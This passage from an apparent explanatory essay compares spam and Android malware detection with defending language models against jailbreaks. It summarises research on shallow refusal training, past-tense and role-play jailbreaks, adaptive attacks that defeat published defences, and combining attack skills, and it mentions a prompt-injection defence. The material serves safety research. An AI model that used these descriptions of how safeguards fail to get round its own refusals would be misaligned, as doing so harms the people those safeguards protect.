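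The simplest use of this information is a blacklist of addresses. Most blacklists were updating hourly by 2007, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update. Others rented botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have secretly taken over. In 2008 researchers infiltrated a botnet called Storm and found that a major blacklist included 81% of the computers that had reported on their deliveries. Most of those were on the list before the researchers saw them receive any orders. For computers that joined the list later, the median delay was 1.5 hours, one of the shortest response times recorded for defenders of any kind.

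The same researchers measured what the spam earned. They changed the links in some of Storm's messages so that people who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised shop. Over 26 days, almost 350 million messages for an online pharmacy led to 28 attempted purchases worth $2,732 in total, or about one purchase for every 12 million messages. Sending that many messages at market rates would have cost over $25,000, so the campaign could be profitable only if the spammers ran the botnet themselves. This was one campaign with very few sales, but with margins this thin, even a modest improvement in filtering might make spam unprofitable.

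Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, looked for the part of the business that spammers would find hardest to replace. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam over three months, visited the shops, and placed more than 100 orders. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods. Sellers could get a new web address instantly for less than a dollar, while a new merchant account with a bank took days or weeks to set up. The researchers predicted that defenders could do the most damage by putting pressure on banks, though they hadn't tested this. In the following months many of the sellers kept the same bank, but many others managed to switch.

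### The contest in 2025 and 2026

Spam is still a large part of email, though apparently a smaller one than in 2007. The security company Kaspersky (2026) puts it at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. It also counted over 144 million malicious or unwanted attachments, 15% more than the year before. In Russia, CNews' *Спама стало меньше, но новых угроз — больше* (2026) (roughly, "less spam, but more new threats") reports that the Mail email service blocked over 12 billion spam and malicious messages in the first half of 2026, a fall of 14%. Both companies' figures depend on what their own filters recognise as spam.

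Google's filters catch 99.9% of spam, according to a figure quoted in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025). The figure comes without a false positive rate, but that rate is probably low, since few people would use email if it were high.

Language models make it easy to send every recipient a differently worded message. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites evidence that older filters, which rely on keywords, sender reputation and similar fixed signs, perform significantly worse on mail that a language model has reworded. It also cites evidence that people click on AI-written phishing messages (fraudulent mail meant to steal passwords or money) about as often as on human-written ones. It is hard to establish how much spam language models now write, because a well-reworded message carries no reliable mark of its origin.

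Defenders also use language models. The same paper generated 19,800 variants from 3,300 real emails and tested two models as filters. Both were good at spotting phishing without special training but struggled to separate ordinary spam from legitimate mail, partly because people disagree about where the line is. Proofpoint, which sells email security, says AI-written mail also lacks the odd behaviour that many detectors look for (The Hacker News, *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports*, 2026). The company recommends judging what a message is meant to achieve. It has a product to sell on that basis, but the advice fits the older record, since a spammer can change a fraud's wording far more easily than its purpose.

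Shorter phishing campaigns don't necessarily mean that defenders are winning. The average campaign lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the internet company Akamai reported in *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived* (Lagonsin, 2026). But attackers were also moving to new sites faster, sometimes within hours of a takedown. In the queueing calculation, L has roughly halved. If attackers also launch campaigns twice as often, λL and the public's exposure stay about the same.

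### How jailbreaks differ from spam

Spammers need volume. When it takes 12 million messages to make one sale, a filter that misses one in a thousand can ruin the business. Someone who wants a single dangerous answer from a chat model may need to succeed only once. If each attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a program that made a thousand attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The error rate that makes spam bearable could therefore be far too high for a model that can help with weapons. Spam is a closer comparison for attackers who also need scale, such as fraudsters who want a model to write thousands of letters.

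Spam is also easier to detect because a mass mailing leaves near copies in thousands of inboxes, including trap addresses, while a jailbreak can stay in one private conversation. Developers can close attackers' accounts, much as spam defenders block senders, but this doesn't stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer. There may also be no bank to pressure if the attacker wants knowledge instead of money.

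The biggest difference is that spam recipients are victims with good reason to report it, while the person who sees a successful jailbreak is usually the one who wanted it. Developers therefore have to find jailbreaks themselves, through monitoring, paid testers and public forums. Retraining a classifier on attacks it has already flagged does little to help it catch the ones it missed. Hotmail could retrain within an hour because labels were already coming in, but a developer may wait a long time for the first example of a new jailbreak.

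Email providers have to guess a stranger's purpose from the message alone, but model developers have the advantage of being able to check the model's answer before the user sees it. An output classifier can look for dangerous content in the answer however the attacker worded the request, although attackers can try to get the model to disguise its answer too.

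## Malware: how detectors age and how attackers reuse their work

Malware is software written to do harm, such as a phone app that steals passwords. Researchers have built large public archives of dated files, both malicious and harmless, so they can train a detector on one year's files and test it on the next year's. For a long time few researchers did this, and published detectors for Android phones scored as high as 0.99 out of 1, partly because researchers tested them unrealistically.

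### Why random tests flatter a detector

Researchers usually test malware detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle their apps, divide them into ten parts, train the detector on nine and test it on the tenth, repeating this until they have tested on every part. This gives a fair estimate if future apps resemble past ones, but malware comes in families of closely related programs. If a family of 200 apps first appears in October, a random split puts about 180 of them in the training data, which makes the other 20 easy to recognise. A detector trained in September would have to recognise all 200 without having seen any.

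*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) sets three rules for a realistic test. Every training app must be older than every test app. The malicious and harmless apps must come from the same period, because otherwise the detector may learn to tell old from new, as Martins da Cruz and Cormack's spam filter did. The proportion of malware in the test data must be about the same as in the real world. Estimates for Android range from 6% to 19% of apps, and the paper uses 10%.

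The rule about the share of malware matters because of how researchers usually score detectors. The F1 score combines recall, the share of malware that the detector catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A safeguard classifier that blocks 95 of 100 attacks but also blocks 99 harmless inputs has a recall of 95% and a precision of 49%, so its F1 score is 0.65. Precision rises with the share of malware in the test, even if the detector is no better. A detector that flags every app has an F1 score of 0.95 when 90% of the test apps are malicious, but only 0.18 when 10% are. MaMaDroid, a prominent Android detector, got its top F1 score of 0.99 in a test with 86% malware.

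To measure the effect of their rules, Pendlebury and colleagues collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. They labeled the apps using VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as malware if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out apps flagged by one to three products, which probably made the test easier.

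They tested MaMaDroid, which looks for patterns in how an app's functions call each other, and DREBIN, which checks for simple features such as permissions and web addresses and adds up a weight for each. These are the F1 scores with 10% malware in both training and test data:

| Choice of training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Test apps older than training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
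| Malicious and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The realistic test cut DREBIN's score by about a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half.

### Measuring the decline

One score for two years of testing can't show how a detector aged. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore scored each month separately and took the area under the resulting curve, which they call AUT (area under time):

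AUT(f, N) = 1/(N−1) × Σ [f(k) + f(k+1)]/2

Here N is the number of months, f(k) is the score in month k, and the sum runs from k = 1 to N−1. Suppose a detector's F1 scores in four successive months are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, which add up to 2.10. Dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70. A detector that stayed at 0.9 would have an AUT of 0.90. A detector that improved, with the same four scores in reverse order, would also get 0.70, so the monthly scores are still worth checking.

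Over the 24 test months, DREBIN had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A deep-learning detector that used DREBIN's features did best, with 0.64, although DREBIN beat it for the first few months.

That lead disappeared in *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of the study that doubled the data to 259,230 apps and tested over four years. DREBIN and the deep-learning detector scored 0.85 and 0.84 in cross-validation, but their four-year AUTs were 0.50 and 0.49. Most of DREBIN's decline came within two years, with an AUT of 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth.

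In *Robust Machine Learning for Malware Detection over Time*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) searched the original data for the cause of DREBIN's decline. The detector's average score for harmless apps hardly changed, but its average for malware fell steadily and after ten months was on the harmless side of the threshold. About 100 of more than 465,000 features caused most of the decline. Some were typical of harmless apps, mostly common web addresses, and had begun to appear in malware. Others had been typical of malware but had gone out of use.

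Angioni and colleagues limited how much weight a malware detector could put on unstable features, and the resulting detector aged more slowly than DREBIN. Spam filters had the same trouble when they relied on innocent words like "meeting". The malware result supports Brückner and Scheffer's conclusion that a spam filter its designer can't change shouldn't rely heavily on a few telling words.

### Longer and newer records

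The longest Android record is in Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, with just over a million apps from 2013 to 2025 (except 2015). They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated the detectors. The best of the four on the held-back months had these average results:

| Test apps | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
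|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 51% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 64% | 1.3% |

The detector went from missing one malicious app in fifty to missing about two in three, while its false positive rate fell. A company that judged the detector by customer complaints about wrongly blocked apps would think it was improving.

Scores dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovered from 2019 to 2022, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, which breaks the rule that test data should contain a realistic share of malware. Less malware in the test data would lower the F1 scores but wouldn't change the share of malware missed.

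Malware changed a great deal over this period. The archive includes 1,380 families, and only ten appeared in every year up to 2024. More than 150,000 malicious apps didn't fit any family that the researchers' labelling tool could name.

Detectors for other kinds of file seem to age more slowly than Android detectors. Kan and colleagues trained one on three months of Windows programs from 2017, and it had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months. They suggest that Windows malware changes less because Windows changes less often than Android. A detector for malicious PDF documents scored 0.97 over ten weeks, though that may be too short a period to show much.

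For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files in six formats, mostly Windows programs, from September 2023 to December 2024. A detector trained on the first 52 weeks caught 94% of the malware from the last 12 weeks, with a false positive rate of 1%, so a few months of ageing did little harm.

The detector performed much worse on 6,315 malicious files that all of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal had missed at first. When VirusTotal scanned these files again a month or more later, at least five products flagged each one. Joyce and colleagues measure performance by average precision across all levels of recall, where 1 is perfect. The detector scored 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.90 on malware from 75 families absent from its training data, and 0.57 on the files that every product had initially missed.

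The two lower scores are partly due to test data with a much smaller share of malware, which reduces precision. But the detector did worse on the files that every product had missed than on those from new families, even though the missed files were more numerous. Many of the missed files were no newer than the training data, so age can't be the main explanation. They evaded detectors by chance or because someone had designed them to, and a detector can miss such files on the day it is released.

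### What it costs to keep a detector current

A company can retrain its detector every month, but people must first label the new apps as malicious or benign. Kan and colleagues compared several ways to reduce this work over their four test years. In active learning, people label only the apps the detector classifies with the least confidence, and the company retrains the detector on those. With rejection, the detector sets low-confidence apps aside for a person to check and is never retrained.

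| Method | Apps that people label or check | AUT, DREBIN | AUT, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Active learning, 1% of apps | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Active learning, 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Active learning, 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Retraining on all apps | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Rejection | 29,391 (DREBIN) or 35,127 (deep learning) | 0.54 | 0.61 |

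Labelling 1% of the apps gave nearly half the improvement of labelling all of them. Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand. At that rate, labelling 1% of the apps in this experiment takes about half a day each month, while labelling all of them would take an impossible 52 days. Rejection did worse than active learning with 1% of the apps labelled, and it gave people about fifteen times as many apps to check.

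Real companies handle far more files. An antivirus company can receive hundreds of thousands of new files a day, and 1% of 200,000 is 2,000 files, or 25 times what the average company can label. A detector therefore has to work with labels for only a tiny share of files, and choosing the right ones matters a lot.

In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found that a detector trained on a year of apps fell from an F1 score of 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Their own detector represents each app as a point in a space. Training pulls apps from the same malware family close together, keeps different malware families fairly near each other, and pushes malicious and harmless apps at least a set distance apart. A malware family that is new to the detector then tends to land near other malware. If an app lands between the malicious and harmless groups,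 its nearest neighbours have conflicting labels, and the detector passes it to a person.

In a test on apps from mid-2013 to 2018, a detector that was never updated missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier method missed 14%, while a new method missed 9% and had fewer false positives. The new method needed only 50 labels a month to match earlier methods using 400.

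The detector did worse on newer apps. On data from July 2020 to December 2021, it missed 28% of malware with 200 labels a month and 21% with 400. Chen and colleagues took the labels from VirusTotal's current records instead of from analysts, often years after an app had appeared. Antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle, according to research that Pendlebury and colleagues cite, so a company that has to label apps within the month will get some wrong.

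A malware detector called DroidEvolver learned from its own classifications instead of human labels. Other researchers later found that its mistakes quickly corrupted its training.

A company can also catch more malware without new labels by changing the mix of training data. When Pendlebury and colleagues raised the share of malware in MaMaDroid's training data from 10% to 50%, its AUT rose from 0.32 to 0.53, but its false alarms also rose from 274 to 4,160.

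### What malware writers keep

Attackers also have to update their work, and they try to do it with little effort. Calleja, Tapiador and Caballero (2018), in *The MalSource Dataset*, collected the source code of 456 pieces of malware from 428 families, written between 1975 and 2016. Source code is valuable evidence because malware usually circulates only in compiled form, which hides much of how its developers built it. The researchers used software to find passages shared between programs, then checked the matches by hand. Among the 115 projects written in C or C++, they confirmed 984 shared passages, averaging 112 lines.

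Much of the shared code did routine work, such as reading file formats or communicating over a network. Some of it did the harm, such as breaking into a computer or spreading to the next one. Malware writers also copied plain data, including lists of common passwords and the names of antivirus programs to shut down. The longest shared passage was a 22,709-line tool for disguising a finished program, which appeared in both a worm and a botnet from 2009. Such tools let an attacker change how old malware looks without rewriting it.

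Most code sharing was between programs written one to four years apart, which suggests that the same people or their associates were reusing their own work. Some code lasted longer, including a passage of about 3,000 lines that appeared in a program from 2004 and again in others from 2013 and 2014.

These programs are not a random sample. Most are viruses, and more than half date from 1995 to 2005. Their code had also leaked or been published, which makes copying easier. Source code from the most sophisticated attackers rarely leaks, so the study can't show how much of it they reuse.

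Reuse makes sense for attackers because malware now takes much more work to write. Calleja and colleagues estimate that early malware took one person a month or two, while later projects took teams six to eight months or more. Changing a program's appearance takes far less work. They cite a study that sorted 23.9 million malicious files into about 17,700 families, an average of roughly 1,350 files per family.

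Antivirus products traditionally recognise malware by a signature, a distinctive sequence of bytes in the file. A signature is quick to make and rarely causes false alarms, but an attacker can often defeat it by disguising the same program again. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE, is based on the observation that attackers' techniques last much longer than their files. It describes what attackers do, such as scheduling a task to relaunch their program after the computer restarts. A defender who watches for unexpected scheduled tasks can catch many programs, including ones nobody has seen before.

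A signature identifies a particular piece of malware, so it can stop working when the attacker changes the code. A technique, such as scheduling a task to run the malware, can stay the same across campaigns. But watching for techniques risks more false alarms, since system administrators schedule tasks all the time.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

Attackers can also save a weakness for later. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research organisation RAND, examines real zero-days from 2002 to 2016. It distinguishes how long a flaw stays secret from the collision rate, the share of flaws that someone else independently finds and discloses in a given period.

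The flaws stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to findings that Durusau quotes. Collisions, in which someone else finds the same flaw, were rare. CyberScoop reports rates of 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. At 5.7% a year, collisions alone would take about 12 years to expose half of a stockpile. A flaw can also become unusable sooner, for example if an update happens to remove the faulty code.

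These figures are uncertain. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that the researchers didn't reveal who supplied their data and that more than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public. BASIC, a security think tank, argues that the collision rate is too low because the study leaves out other groups searching the same software. It also objects that the study counts a flaw's life from its discovery instead of from when an attacker could first use it, and that some dates rely on people's memories. BASIC prefers the median lifetime of 5.07 years because a few very old flaws pull the average up.

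The queueing calculation, though, depends on the average lifetime. An attacker who finds only one flaw every seven years, and whose flaws last seven years on average, has at least one available 63% of the time.

Jailbreaks probably don't last nearly as long as software exploits, since developers replace their models far more often than software makers rewrite old code. Many jailbreaks require only ordinary language, so more people can look for them, and different people should independently find the same one more often. No comparable study has measured how often this happens.

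### What carries over to jailbreaks

The same testing rules apply directly to jailbreak classifiers. Known jailbreaks come in families of variants, as malware does, so a classifier tested on a random split will look better than it is. Developers should train it on older attacks and test it on newer ones, mixed with a realistic share of harmless conversations. Jailbreak classifiers also age, and the Android results suggest that the main effect may be more missed attacks.

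Active learning should also help. A developer could send the conversations a classifier is least certain about to human reviewers and retrain on their verdicts. This works for attacks the classifier partly recognises. If a new strategy makes a harmful request look ordinary, the classifier will confidently label it harmless, and the conversation won't reach a reviewer. Reviewing a random sample of conversations as well might catch a few of these.

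Antivirus companies can find the attacks they missed more easily than chat model developers can, because malware leaves a file behind. Victims and security staff can send the file to VirusTotal, where dozens of companies examine it, and a file that they all miss today may get the right label next month. The developer of a hosted chat model has every attack in its logs, which an antivirus company does not, but nothing in the logs marks which jailbreaks succeeded. Privacy also limits how freely developers can share conversations.

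Malware writers reuse code because replacing it could take a team months. A jailbreak strategy may fit into a paragraph, so it is easy to keep, share and rewrite. Blocking one strategy therefore probably sets an attacker back less than blocking an established piece of malware.

Antivirus companies can send an update to millions of computers without changing anything else on them. The developer of a hosted model can likewise update a safeguard classifier separately from the model, but not the refusals that the model learned in safety fine-tuning. Once people have downloaded a model to their own computers, its developer can't make them install an update.

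## Experiments on how far one round of safety training generalises

If a developer can't update a model's refusals between releases, those refusals have to cover attacks invented after training ended. Researchers can test how well the refusals generalise by training a model to refuse one set of attacks and then trying different ones.

### What refusal training teaches

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, uses pairs of a harmful prompt and a refusal. A language model writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and gives every possible next token a probability. For each pair, the training program calculates how likely the model is to write that refusal, and turns the probability into a loss:

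loss = −log p(refusal | prompt)

The probability of the whole refusal is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the loss is a sum with one term per token. The program adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over thousands of pairs. With invented numbers and natural logarithms, a four-token refusal might change like this:

| | I | cannot | do | that | Whole refusal |
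|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 2% | 50% | 90% | 90% | 0.8% |
| Loss before training | 3.91 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4.82 |
| Probability after training | 98% | 98% | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Loss after training | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The program averages the loss over only the prompts in the training data. Because all prompts share the same parameters, a model that learns to refuse one request usually refuses similar ones too, but the loss doesn't measure how similar they have to be. The average can also be low when the model fails on a training prompt. For example, an average loss of 0.01 over 1,000 prompts could mean a loss near zero on 999 of them and a loss of 10 on the last, which the model would then refuse about once in 22,000 attempts.

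A model could also reach a low loss by refusing everything, so developers mix in harmless prompts with helpful answers. This doesn't always work well. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three small open models to refuse, using three methods. One was plain supervised fine-tuning on 4,000 safety prompts and 16,000 ordinary ones. Another added written reasoning before each decision. The third, preference training, gave the model a good and a bad answer to the same prompt and taught it to favour the good one. They then tried 2,000 jailbreak prompts unlike the training data, and 250 harmless requests that look dangerous:

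| Training | Llama: jailbreaks that worked | Llama: harmless requests refused | Gemma: jailbreaks | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: jailbreaks | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| With reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Preference training | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

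Plain fine-tuning made Llama refuse ten times as many harmless requests and stopped only about one in seven of the jailbreaks that had worked before. The model had apparently learned to react to alarming words more than to harmful purposes. Preference training did much better against jailbreaks, but it used different training prompts, which may explain part of the gain.

The measured benefit of safety training depends as much on the test as on the method. On another set of direct requests and six well-known kinds of attack, training with reasoning cut Llama's failures from 65.5% to 6.7%, but on the less familiar jailbreaks in the table, it cut them by only ten percentage points. A developer who ran only the easier test would badly overrate the training. These figures don't measure commercial models, because large developers train far bigger models on far more data.

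### Early explanations of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two reasons why safety training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the training before it, so a model may understand a harmful request in a form that it never learned to refuse.

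"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" tested about 30 attacks on GPT-4 and on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on Claude failed, but Claude also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. The training didn't stop other kinds of attack, at least one of which worked for each of 32 harmful requests.

Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve this, because new abilities bring new weaknesses. GPT-4 could follow some disguised requests that the older GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't decode.

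Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that simply rewording harmful requests in the past tense raised their success rate against GPT-4o from 1% to 88%, with 20 attempts per request. When they added such rewordings to the training data of GPT-3.5 Turbo, it learned to refuse them, so the gap was easy to close once it had been found.

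Studies of models' internals have found that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still fail to refuse it. *HARC* (2026) found that the internal signal for harmfulness is partly separate from the one for refusal in two small models, and suggests that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal whether or not the harm signal is present. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs of recognition grow stronger as a harmful answer continues. This is mildly good news for defenders, since a model that already recognises a harmful request may need only a better link between recognition and refusal.

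The best-known explanation from 2024 comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mostly changed the probabilities of an answer's first few tokens. In the same paper, a version of Llama 2 with no safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when its answers were made to start with a short apology and refusal. A model can therefore appear safe when it has learned little more than how to begin a refusal, and it is then vulnerable to anything that makes it begin differently.

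Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for this in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Once a refusal has begun, even an untrained model tends to continue it, so the later tokens are already likely and training on them teaches the model little. In the invented example above, the first token accounts for more than four-fifths of the fall in loss. Their proof is an idealisation, because it assumes that the later tokens are almost certain, while the probabilities in the two models they measured levelled off at around one half.

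To extend safety training further into the answer, Qi and colleagues used 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of attacks that rely on a harmful opening fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, while general quality fell only slightly. The success rate of an attack that automatically searches for a string of characters to add to the request fell by a smaller proportion, from 36.5% to 18.4% on one test and from 65.6% to 19.0% on another. More recently, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did.

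Safety training that extends deeper into a response may still not be enough. Lyu and colleagues showed that a model can return to a harmful answer even after a long stretch of refusal, and they argue that training should teach the model to recover from any point in its response.

### A narrow test of training against attacks

Developers may have been attempting too much. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from helping with just one task, making a bomb. They counted an answer as a failure only if it went well beyond an encyclopedia entry and was detailed enough to produce a lethal device.

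One of their defences was static adversarial training, in which the developer collects known attacks and trains the model once to refuse them. They used 3,725 attacks covering many kinds of harm, mixed with harmless prompts, and made three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo with different proportions of attacks in the training data. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | Before this training | 11% attacks | 15% attacks | 16% attacks |
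|---|---|---|---|---|
| 321 known jailbreaks | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Program that rewords its prompts after each failure | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unfamiliar kind of request | 100% | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Automated search for added characters | 100% | 97% | 51% | 0% |

The training stopped every known jailbreak and also an automated attacker that adapts by rewording its requests. Wang and colleagues point out that these rewordings closely resembled the training attacks, so stopping them may not show generalisation. The unfamiliar request, which one of the researchers had found by hand, still worked on all three versions of the model. The team graded only ten answers from each version, so the difference between success rates of 10% and 60% may be partly luck, but even one detailed answer in ten is a serious failure. The version that withstood the automated attacker did worst on the unfamiliar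 request, so no single setting protected against both.

Safeguard classifiers had similar gaps. One was built on GPT-4o, a more capable model than the other classifiers used. It caught every explicit answer to the unfamiliar request and refused only 0.24% of ordinary prompts, but a different attack, written to mislead classifiers, defeated it completely.

Defences that do well against fixed attacks have continued to do much worse against attacks that adapt. In October 2025, researchers who adapted their attacks to 12 published defences got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. *Self-Evolving Defense* reports a lower success rate for adaptive attacks, about one episode in three, against a guard that had nearly stopped a fixed attack.

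More computing power might help a defender who trains only once. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) measured how much extra computing helped each side on several tasks, including spam detection. At every model size studied, attacks succeeded more often when attacker and defender both doubled their computing. But the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and if that trend continued far enough, defence would eventually take less computing than attack. Larger models' defences also often carried over better to a new kind of attack.

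### The case for a limited set of skills

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument that training once could work. They propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills from earlier ones. If so, a developer wouldn't have to foresee every attack. It would be enough to identify the skills and train the model on many combinations of them.

They examined 32 papers on jailbreaks published between November 2022 and November 2024. An automated process extracted 16,901 skills from the attacks, many of them near duplicates, and the researchers used dictionary learning to reduce these to about 397 basic skills, which they call primitives. In its usual form, dictionary learning represents each item as a list of numbers and looks for a small set of building blocks such that

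skill ≈ w₁ × primitive₁ + w₂ × primitive₂ + …

with nearly all the weights w equal to zero. Allowing more non-zero weights gives a closer match but a less useful explanation, so the method penalises them. A language model then wrote a readable description of each primitive.

For example, the fraudster's notebook might include "say that the neighbours have already given" and "say that the collection closes tonight". If he used both in a speech about a lifeboat, the speech would be new to the residents, but someone who had read the notebook would recognise each part.

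In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas and colleagues tested whether this applies to jailbreaks by building the dictionary from attacks published before 15 August 2024 and using it to reconstruct skills from later attacks. This follows the rule from malware research that training data must be older than test data. On average, five to seven primitives were enough to reconstruct an unseen skill. As they added more attacks to the dictionary, its ability to explain unseen ones rose and then levelled off, which they interpret as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is new.

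That is reasonable, but the curve could level off for other reasons. Academics read each other's papers, so published attacks may resemble each other more than attacks in general do. A dictionary of 397 primitives is also very flexible, since there are about 290 trillion ways to choose seven of them. The later attacks also cover only about three months, and a released model may have to withstand attacks for longer.

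Explaining an attack is also easier than stopping it, so the training results matter more. The researchers combined attack skills to rewrite harmful requests in many ways, then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, to resist the rewritten requests. Both became substantially more robust to unseen attacks, including some multi-turn ones. One of the trained models resisted most families of attack better than o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. Adding more kinds of skill helped more than adding more examples, and training on combinations of several skills helped against the more elaborate attacks.

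*Adversarial Déjà Vu* reports that the trained model refused harmless requests about as often as the commercial models in the comparison. That is an achievement, given how easily the same Llama model started to refuse harmless requests in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues. It suggests that training on many skills teaches a model more about harmful purposes than training on many similar examples does.

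### What attackers could do in response

The later attacks in this test were new to the trained models, but their inventors had designed them to beat other models. Hotmail's engineers had the same problem when they tested filters on stored mail. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, gives a way to write this down. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D for the mix of attacks in the test. The experiment measures

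average failure of model θ on attacks from D

while a released model faces

average failure of model θ on attacks from D(θ)

where D(θ) is the mix that attackers produce after they have studied that particular model. The two can be close if attackers don't learn, and far apart if they do. Nothing in the first number limits the second.

An attacker facing a model trained on combinations could look for combinations that the training covered poorly. There is no shortage of them. The 397 primitives form 78,606 pairs, over 10 million groups of three and about 80 billion groups of five. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, model a defender who has a limited budget to spread over such combinations. For a single harmful goal, and if training on one combination doesn't help with any other, the attacker's success rate is

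1 − c/n

where n is the number of combinations and c is the number that the defender could afford to block completely. A defender who can afford 1,000 of the 78,606 pairs would lose 98.7% of the time.

The result then depends on how much the training transfers. If training on any pair gives every other pair a thousandth of its protection, and these contributions add up, a budget of 1,000 is enough to block all 78,606 pairs in the same model. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* provides evidence that real transfer is well above zero, but it measures transfer on attacks that were not chosen for being hard to transfer to. A learning attacker will look for the pair that benefits least, so a high average gives little protection if transfer to that pair is low.

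Wu and colleagues note that mixing skills into an elaborate disguise can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker, so many of the 80 billion combinations are probably worthless.

A defence against prompt injection, a related kind of attack, has had a harder test. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in something that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found that training on a strong attacker's examples could still leave a model exposed, because the attacker kept repeating whatever had worked. They therefore rewarded a simulated attacker for successful attacks that weren't covered by a growing dictionary of earlier strategies, and trained the defender on the results. Each of six kinds of adaptive attack then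 succeeded less than 10% of the time, and the average success rates on two models were 2.9% and 3.8%.

This is encouraging because these attackers did respond to the finished defence, but it doesn't settle the matter for jailbreaks. He and colleagues also taught the agent to check each action against the user's original request, so the result can't be credited to varied training alone. That check doesn't help against a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. The adaptive attackers were also programs that revised their prompts during a test, rather than people with months to look for a new idea.

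Attackers may also find skills that no dictionary from 2024 could contain. If a new model can understand a kind of input that older models couldn't, attackers can present requests in a new way. This happened with GPT-4, which could read disguised requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't. A developer can retrain on these skills for the next release only after someone has found them.

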